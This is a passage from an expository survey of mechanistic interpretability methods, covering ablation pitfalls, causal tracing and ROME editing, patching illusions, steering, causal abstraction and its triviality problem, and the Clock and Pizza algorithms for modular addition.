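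A chain of such claims can also mislead, because the first cause may not affect the final outcome. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, if A in a network raises both B and C by 1, and the output is B − C, then A affects B and B affects the output, but changing A does not change the output. Mueller expects this to be common in networks because so many paths connect any two components.

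Researchers who keep only the components that affect the final output can therefore miss the ones that explain how an important component gets its value. In the small language model Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature direction for "the next item in a sequence", which drives the next number, but no earlier components that fed into that direction. Mueller repeated the search but targeted the direction's activation instead of the model's output. This revealed earlier directions that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing sequences, which begin to explain what activates the "next item" direction.

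### When removing either part changes nothing

Suppose two components, a and b, both have the value 1, and the output is the larger of the two. If we set either one to 0, the output is still 1 because of the other. If we set both to 0, the output falls to 0. Someone who ablated the components one at a time would conclude that neither a nor b matters, although together they fully determine the output.

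Mueller calls this overdetermination and compares it to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Woodward's definition correctly counts a as a cause, since setting a to 2 would change the output to 2. One failed ablation therefore doesn't prove that no intervention would change the output.

Restoring components to a damaged run gives different results from removing them from a working one:

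| Output | Set one component to 0 when both are 1 | Set one component to 1 when both are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of a and b | No change | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| The smaller of a and b | Falls from 1 to 0 | No change |
| a + b | Falls from 2 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

Each test misses something the other finds. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing both, and Mueller agrees. Searching through combinations would be more thorough but quickly becomes impractical. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and more than 178 million groups of three.

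Language models also have backups that start working only when something else fails. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy a name into the answer, and other heads that take over some of this work when researchers ablate the first group. McGrath and colleagues observed later layers compensating for the loss of an earlier one, which they called the Hydra effect. This self-repair makes ablation underestimate what a component contributes. The ablation shows no effect if the backup compensates completely, but if it compensates partly, researchers will probably find the main component and overlook the backup until they have removed the main one.

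One remedy is to ablate the main component while holding the backup at its normal value. The output then falls, which shows that the main component was supplying the answer. An ordinary ablation instead shows whether the model can produce the answer without that component. Both results are correct, but a reader can't tell from "the head is responsible for the answer" which one the researchers obtained.

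It is less clear how often two components do the same job at the same time. Mueller reported in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this in a large language model, although there was good evidence for backups and for redundancy in general. When components have similar effects, those effects often add up, as in the table's last row, and ablating one component at a time then reveals them.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

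Meng and colleagues wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs. They first run the model on the intact prompt and save its activations. In the second run, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the saved activations, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

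Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the MLPs at their damaged values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped. Freezing attention had no comparable effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

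To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes the second weight matrix of one MLP:

new W₂ = W₂ + abᵀ

ROME chooses the vectors a and b so that the MLP's response to "Space Needle" leads the model to answer, for example, "Paris". On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the intended answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded 99.6% of the time, so ROME's success does not by itself confirm that the facts were where tracing had located them.

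*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

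These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at nearly every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so facts with strong tracing effects could not score much higher than facts with weak ones. Hase and colleagues got stronger evidence from further tests, which used four editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these tests, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the prompt, which is very close to what tracing measures.

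Hase and colleagues think tracing shows which states carry information about the fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored. Vilas and colleagues had this result in mind when they warned against guessing what a component does.

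Newer results are also evidence against a fixed location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing a fact about the Eiffel Tower's location identified layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, but they suggest that the layer identified depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the fact.

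*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Even the 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, while they compared individual facts within a layer. The paper chose where to edit by testing different layers and token positions, which seems sensible for now.

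### A patch that creates its own path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can have the expected effect through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number x to its output y by way of three units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also holds the number but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but its activation is always zero.

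Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the activation vector's component along one direction with the component from a run on 5. This patch leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Patching along h₃ turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. But patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Anyone who looked only at the output would think that the network uses the diagonal to carry the number.

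Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. If a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched first this MLP and then the residual stream for the direction that, when patched, most shifts the model's preference from "Mary" to "John". In the table, a fall of 100% means that "Mary" no longer leads "John" on average.

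| What they patched | Fall in the lead of the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
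| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot influence the output. Patching the entire MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. An MLP can contain many such directions because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions, which leaves at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space disconnected from the output. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search found an even more effective direction. This is strong evidence that finding such a direction need not reveal anything the MLP learned.

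The direction in the residual stream passes the same tests. It is also close to the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and the heads that signal the name's position write to it. Here the researchers could identify which components write the signal and which read it, as well as show that patching it works.

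The illusion may also explain why facts are so easy to edit in the wrong place. ROME's edit and a patch along one direction both add a multiple of a fixed vector to the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues found interventions on single directions that closely matched many of ROME's edits, and these interventions had almost no effect without their disconnected part. An edit can therefore open a new path through an MLP whether or not the fact was already stored there.

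In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions can rule out good explanations. In the toy network, they removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gave an output of only 1.8, so even h₃ seemed to fail the test.

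This objection depends on the length of the remainder. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. But the diagonal then passes too, because in a network with a single output, every direction that can affect the output leaves the same remainder apart from its length or sign. The toy network is too small for this test to distinguish h₃ from the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in this network, since a rotation of the three units would swap the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

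Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. They consider a patch that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and patches in their own work often change around 85%. They also say the percentage fall in the lead can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right answer drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the lead falls by about half while the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three patches of this size together would change the answer. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues also trained each direction on a single pair, and Wu and colleagues reasonably doubt that such a direction would work on any others.

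Neither side denies that a patch can activate a normally dormant path, and researchers have since tried to guard against it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and looks for directions that vary independently of each other instead of those with the largest effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with patches of the whole state at the same place. As the table shows, patching even the validated direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than patching the whole stream. The current dispute is mainly about how much of the effect is the network's own, rather than whether the search can inflate it.

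### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet used steering. Such experiments show what an activation can do, which may differ from what it does on normal text. Suppose an activation h stays between 0 and 1 on normal text, and the next layer computes h − 5 and replaces negative results with zero. Setting h to 10 produces an output of 5, so we could steer the model by changing h. But on normal text the output is always zero, so ablating h changes nothing.

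In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether successful steering shows where a model represents truthfulness. They started from a method by Li and colleagues, which uses probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B and adds a vector to each selected head's output to make the model answer more truthfully. At first the selected heads seemed special, because the same procedure worked much better on them than on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

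But the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so heads on which probes did badly may just have received poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning that could change attention outputs throughout the model, but editing random sets of heads often worked just as well. The result for the selected heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them. When Wang and Veitch edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and probes had not done well on any of those five heads.

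Wang and Veitch conclude that successful steering provides little or no evidence about where a model encodes a behaviour. That seems right for edits trained to produce the behaviour, since the training can supply what the head lacked. The selected heads may still be relevant to truthfulness. These heads had a slight advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote, although Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence either.

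Keeping each activation within its normal range is sensible but isn't always enough, because the combination of activations can still be unnatural. Suppose that two neurons always take values on a circle of radius 1, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we patch the first neuron's value from the second case into the first, we get (0, 0). Each value is normal for its neuron, but the pair never occurs in the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce such unnatural activations. It calls them harmless if they don't change the network's behaviour, and pernicious if they activate hidden paths or cause changes that appear only in other conditions. If the next layer takes input only from the second neuron, the patch to (0, 0) is harmless. If that layer also contains a neuron that responds when both values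 are near zero, the patch will cause a response that no ordinary input produces.

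## What it means for a network to compute an algorithm

When researchers say that a network "computes" or "implements" something, they usually combine a claim about encoding with a claim about causes. Suppose a network receives three numbers and always outputs their sum, so that it computes the function a + b + c. Different algorithms can compute this function. The network might add a and b first and then c, add b and c first, or look up the answer in a table. The claim that the network "computes a + b first" is about which algorithm it uses. To support this claim, researchers have to find activations that encode a + b and show that these affect the output in the way the algorithm requires.

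### Swapping in a different sum

The theory of causal abstraction turns this requirement into a test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way for interpretability researchers to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The test needs:

1. An algorithm with named variables and a rule for calculating each one. Here S = a + b, and the output is S + c.
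2. A map from the network's activations to the variables, which specifies where S is and how to read its value.
3. Interchange interventions. We run the network on a source input, save the part of the activations that the map assigns to S, and insert it into a run on a base input. We then swap S in the algorithm in the same way and check whether the two outputs match.

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction about the result. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3 and the output is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the output is 15. If we set S to 9 while running the algorithm on the base input, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, so the patched network must also output 12.

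This one swap can't show that the component holds a + b, however. Each number in the source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing the sum of any two raises the answer by 6. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates a + b from the other sums:

| What the swapped component holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
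| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The network implements the algorithm, under the chosen map, if for every pair of inputs

network(base, with the S part from source) = algorithm(base, with S from source)

In practice, researchers test a sample of input pairs and report how often the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. This share, called interchange intervention accuracy, is one measure of an explanation's faithfulness. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, researchers also swap the values of more than one at a time, sometimes taking them from different source inputs.

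### A sum spread over two neurons

Researchers who swap whole neurons assume that each variable has its own set of neurons, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out. This assumption can fail even in a network with two neurons:

h₁ = S + 2c

h₂ = 2S − c

output = (3h₁ + h₂)/5

The output is always S + c. The activations are (9, 3) on the base input and (21, 12) on the source (4, 5, 6). Swapping the first neuron gives an output of 13.2, and swapping the second gives 7.8, so neither neuron holds S. But S has a direction, (1, 2), because raising S by 1 adds 1 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The direction for c, (2, −1), is perpendicular to it. If we replace only the component along (1, 2) with the one from the source, the activations become (15, 15) and the output is 12.

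Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. In the version that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, it learns a matrix R whose columns are a few directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The swap then replaces the base activations with

h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

and gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's.

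*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. For example, a square and a circle followed by a star and a triangle should get a "yes", while two squares followed by a star and a triangle should get a "no". A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no sets of neurons that held the results of the two checks, but they did find both results after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

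### How a rock could run a program

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if we may freely choose how to map physical states to a program's states, nearly any physical system implements any program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A again. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly warmer states. If we map the first and third of these to A and the second to B, the rock counts as running the program.

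David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if it has separate parts corresponding to the parts of the program's state, and these parts affect each other as the program requires. The rock fails this requirement. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly distinguishes interpreting a system as a computer, which depends on the observer's map, from implementing a computation, which depends on how the system's mechanisms respond to interventions.

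Causal abstraction already requires the right responses to interventions, so it may seem safe from this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that it is not safe if the map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations. Every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

| Assumption | Grounds for it |
|---|---|
| We could list the possible inputs as first, second, third and so on | This holds for texts, and for images with a fixed number of pixels |
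| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Transformers with random initial weights satisfy this with probability one |
| In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output, without ties | Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems rare |
| The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | Large networks have room for most reasonable algorithms |
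| The network performs the task correctly | Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without a swap |

The theorem covers only swaps of values that some input, or some earlier swap, would produce. These are the swaps that researchers normally use.

The sum network illustrates the proof's main idea. By the first two assumptions, we can rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input on its own. We name one of these coordinates "S". When we take "S" from the run on (4, 5, 6) and the other coordinates from the run on (1, 2, 3), we get a combination that no ordinary input produces. We can therefore define the map to turn this combination back into any activations not already in use. By the third assumption, some of these make the network output 12, so we choose them. We do the same for every other combination.

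Whoever builds the map works out the answers in advance and stores them in it, so the network never has to add 9 and 3. The same procedure would also appear to show that the network adds b and c first. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) raises the same problem for logic. Without a principled way of encoding logical statements, every network represents all possible logical knowledge.

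### Near-perfect scores from random networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore also reports experiments in which researchers trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the neurons as they were, the linear kind could rotate the activation space, and the nonlinear kind was a neural network that could be run backwards.

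The first experiments used a network with three 16-neuron layers that compared two pairs with more than 99% accuracy. Linear maps for the two checks worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network does its checking early. But nonlinear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. They even scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

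In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task was to calculate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. "B and (A or C)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. Linear maps at the trained layer scored about 100% for the formula a network was trained to use. For the other formula, they scored about 75% in the network trained to use the first and about 65% in the network trained to use the second. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both formulas in both networks, so they could not identify which formula a network had been trained to use.

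The language-model experiments used the same kind of name task that Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. For example, if a prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. Linear maps did well only on the fully trained model.

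Random networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee these results. The results are possible because the map rewrites the activations after each swap and can therefore supply an answer that the network could not produce.

But the maps used in practice have limited capacity. The researchers also tested an algorithm for the pair task that stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing later. For this algorithm, nonlinear maps scored only about 50% on new inputs. They fit more than 99% of a training set of 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% of one with 1.28 million. The map the proof describes would need to store an answer for every combination, and these maps were probably too small to do that.

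### One small network, 45,543 interpretations

More than one explanation may fit even when the map is strictly limited. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then for interpretations of them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed every way of treating its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 ways on average, or 45,543 in total. Such ambiguity arises easily. For example, a neuron whose value is a + b, where a and b are bits, can be 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".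 The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these readings, but often it doesn't.

Méloux and colleagues then started instead with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings of these algorithms onto the network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, so the 85 circuits are not 85 rival theories. But many of the interpretations disagree about which logic gates the network uses. Their maps are also simple, using only the original neurons and ranges of their values, so restricting the map to linear functions would not have excluded them.

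When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can exhaustively search a large language model, so it is unclear how much of this ambiguity remains there.

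### Allowing only simple maps

One response to the triviality problem is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can reveal a variable that is spread over many neurons, but it cannot calculate an XOR, so the network must do more of the computation itself. The definition of a representation in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps that never make a vector longer. The experiment with known algorithms is good evidence for this approach, since only the simpler maps could distinguish the two formulas.

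The restriction assumes that networks encode the variables of their algorithms linearly. This linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every network. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a vector whose direction identifies the symbol and whose size indicates its position in the sequence. A test limited to linear maps could miss variables stored this way. As of 2025, nobody had found such a variable in a pretrained language model, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

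The dilemma in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is that linear maps may miss the algorithm a network uses, while unrestricted maps will find any algorithm, and there is no agreed way to choose a point in between. The same choice arises with probes, because a more powerful probe can learn the task itself. Linear maps also have this problem to some extent, since they sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task. The researchers lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear maps' scores followed the model's learning more closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

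*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes an algorithm and its map to the network as given and studies which changes to the representation would preserve the match. An answer would show how much the map can vary without losing the original variables, but not whether the original map was correct.

### Requiring success on new inputs

The map in the triviality proof covers only a fixed list of inputs, so it is no help with inputs outside that list. Researchers can therefore test a map on inputs that differ from those used to find it. In the first language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, nonlinear maps failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained model, where linear maps also worked reasonably well. This test distinguished the two models without restricting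 the map to linear functions.

It also shows that the inputs have to be new in a relevant way, since new sentences with familiar names were not enough. The requirement assumes that the network encodes a variable in the same way on new inputs as on old ones. If a network used one direction for the order of common names and another for rare ones, a map found on the common names would fail on the rare ones, even though the network computed the order in both cases. The requirement also cannot settle the XOR example, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noisy copies.

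Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this response. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever any map passes the test, because even a strange map would in principle let us control the network by changing the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the pair task. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit checks the second pair separately, but we can infer the result, since the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. With this map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output. To simulate a change in the first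 check, we would have to fix D₁ and also replace the calculation in D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair.

It seems wrong to explain the circuit's success by saying that it checks both pairs and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues trace this reaction to our usual expectation that a good explanation will help us predict what a system will do in situations we have not observed, or after more training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we expect the child to manage arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system can map new inputs to the same variables. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

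This emphasis on prediction can also favour an algorithm that fits less well. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as a match. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly. But a simpler algorithm without the exception may be more useful for predicting other cases, and it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair. If we always preferred the perfect fit, nothing would count as a misrepresentation, which would bring back the disjunction problem.

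### Accepting more than one decomposition

Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that a network has "One True Decomposition". They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. Their example is feature splitting, in which sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations into a few broad feature directions or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. Researchers often treat this as a problem, which assumes that there is one true list of directions.

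Pluralism works well for explanations at different levels. A network might first add a and b, doing that addition digit by digit and carrying ones where necessary. Both descriptions, "adds a and b" and "adds digit by digit", can be correct, and which is more useful depends on whether we want to explain the final answer or a mistake in the tens column.

It is less helpful with the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately kept the behaviour and the type of explanation the same. They point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Two accounts of a network could be related in the same way, and then there would be little reason to choose between them. But if one account treats a neuron as an OR gate and the other as an AND gate, they may predict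 different results for some intervention that nobody has tried. It seems better to look for such an intervention before accepting both.

Pluralists don't have to assume that a network has one correct encoding, but they still need to limit which encodings they accept. Otherwise they would have to accept every algorithm for every network covered by the theorem. Williams and colleagues set a limit by judging decompositions on how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which brings back the requirement to work on new inputs.

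The statement "the model computes the order of the names" therefore doesn't specify which maps the researchers allowed or which inputs they tested, and a reader needs to know both. For the trained Pythia model, it would be more informative to say that a linear map to the order of the names gave fairly accurate swaps, even for names the researchers had not used to find the map.

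## Modular addition, an explanation whose gaps were filled

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 = 37, because we subtract 113 when the total is 113 or more. Researchers have come closer on this task than on any other to replacing "the network computes the answer" with a description of every step.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task. The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and scores each possible answer c. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.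 Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

### Adding angles

Suppose we space the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, so that each number has an angle. Adding the angles of 100 and 50 takes us past a full turn to 37, without a separate step for subtracting 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which places numbers along a line. We can also put consecutive numbers k places apart instead of one, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The angle of a number a is then wa, where w = 2πk/113.

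Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network works in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each c, the final weights form

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

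   and add up the results for all the frequencies.

When a is 100, b is 50 and the answer c is 37, a + b − c is 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value, at every frequency. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

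The third step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that it can store as weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input.

### Strong evidence with a step missing

As evidence, Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and that the later layers used five of those. Ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of these five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55%. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations.

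They also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, the error that training minimises, by 70%. Keeping only the part of the MLP's activations along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing that part raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

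This is strong evidence about the MLP's inputs and outputs, but weaker evidence about what happens between them. Nanda and colleagues explained how two of the attention heads multiply. The weight each of these heads gives to the input *a* varies as a wave in *a* and *b*, and the head multiplies this weight by a vector that contains waves of the same frequency. But these two heads work at frequencies 35 and 52, and the other two heads only amplify the original waves, so the MLP must form the products at the remaining three frequencies. Its neurons, however, can only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

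"The MLP computes the products" was therefore a filler term, because it left out how the MLP gets from the waves to their products. Nanda and colleagues found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) accounted for over 85% of the variance in activations. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values increased the loss by only 3%, but the formula does not explain how the MLP produces them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, later described the MLP as the last black box in these models.

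The sketch was still good enough to explain grokking, which didn't require knowing how the MLP multiplies. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, when weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, removed what the network had memorised. Barez and colleagues call grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. They also describe how Varma and colleagues later treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this, Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that networks can also lose the ability to generalise, or gain only part of it.

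### Averaging instead of multiplying

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention to weight a and b equally, so the networks could not use it to multiply, but these networks still learned the task. Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, and the one they found in the constant-attention networks the Pizza.

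The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, at half the angle we want or directly opposite, so the network has to double its angle. On a clock, for example, the point midway between 11 and 3 is in the direction of 1. Doubling this gives 2, which is 11 + 3 modulo 12. If the average points the opposite way, doubling still gives the right answer, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn.

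Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where there is no angle to double. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

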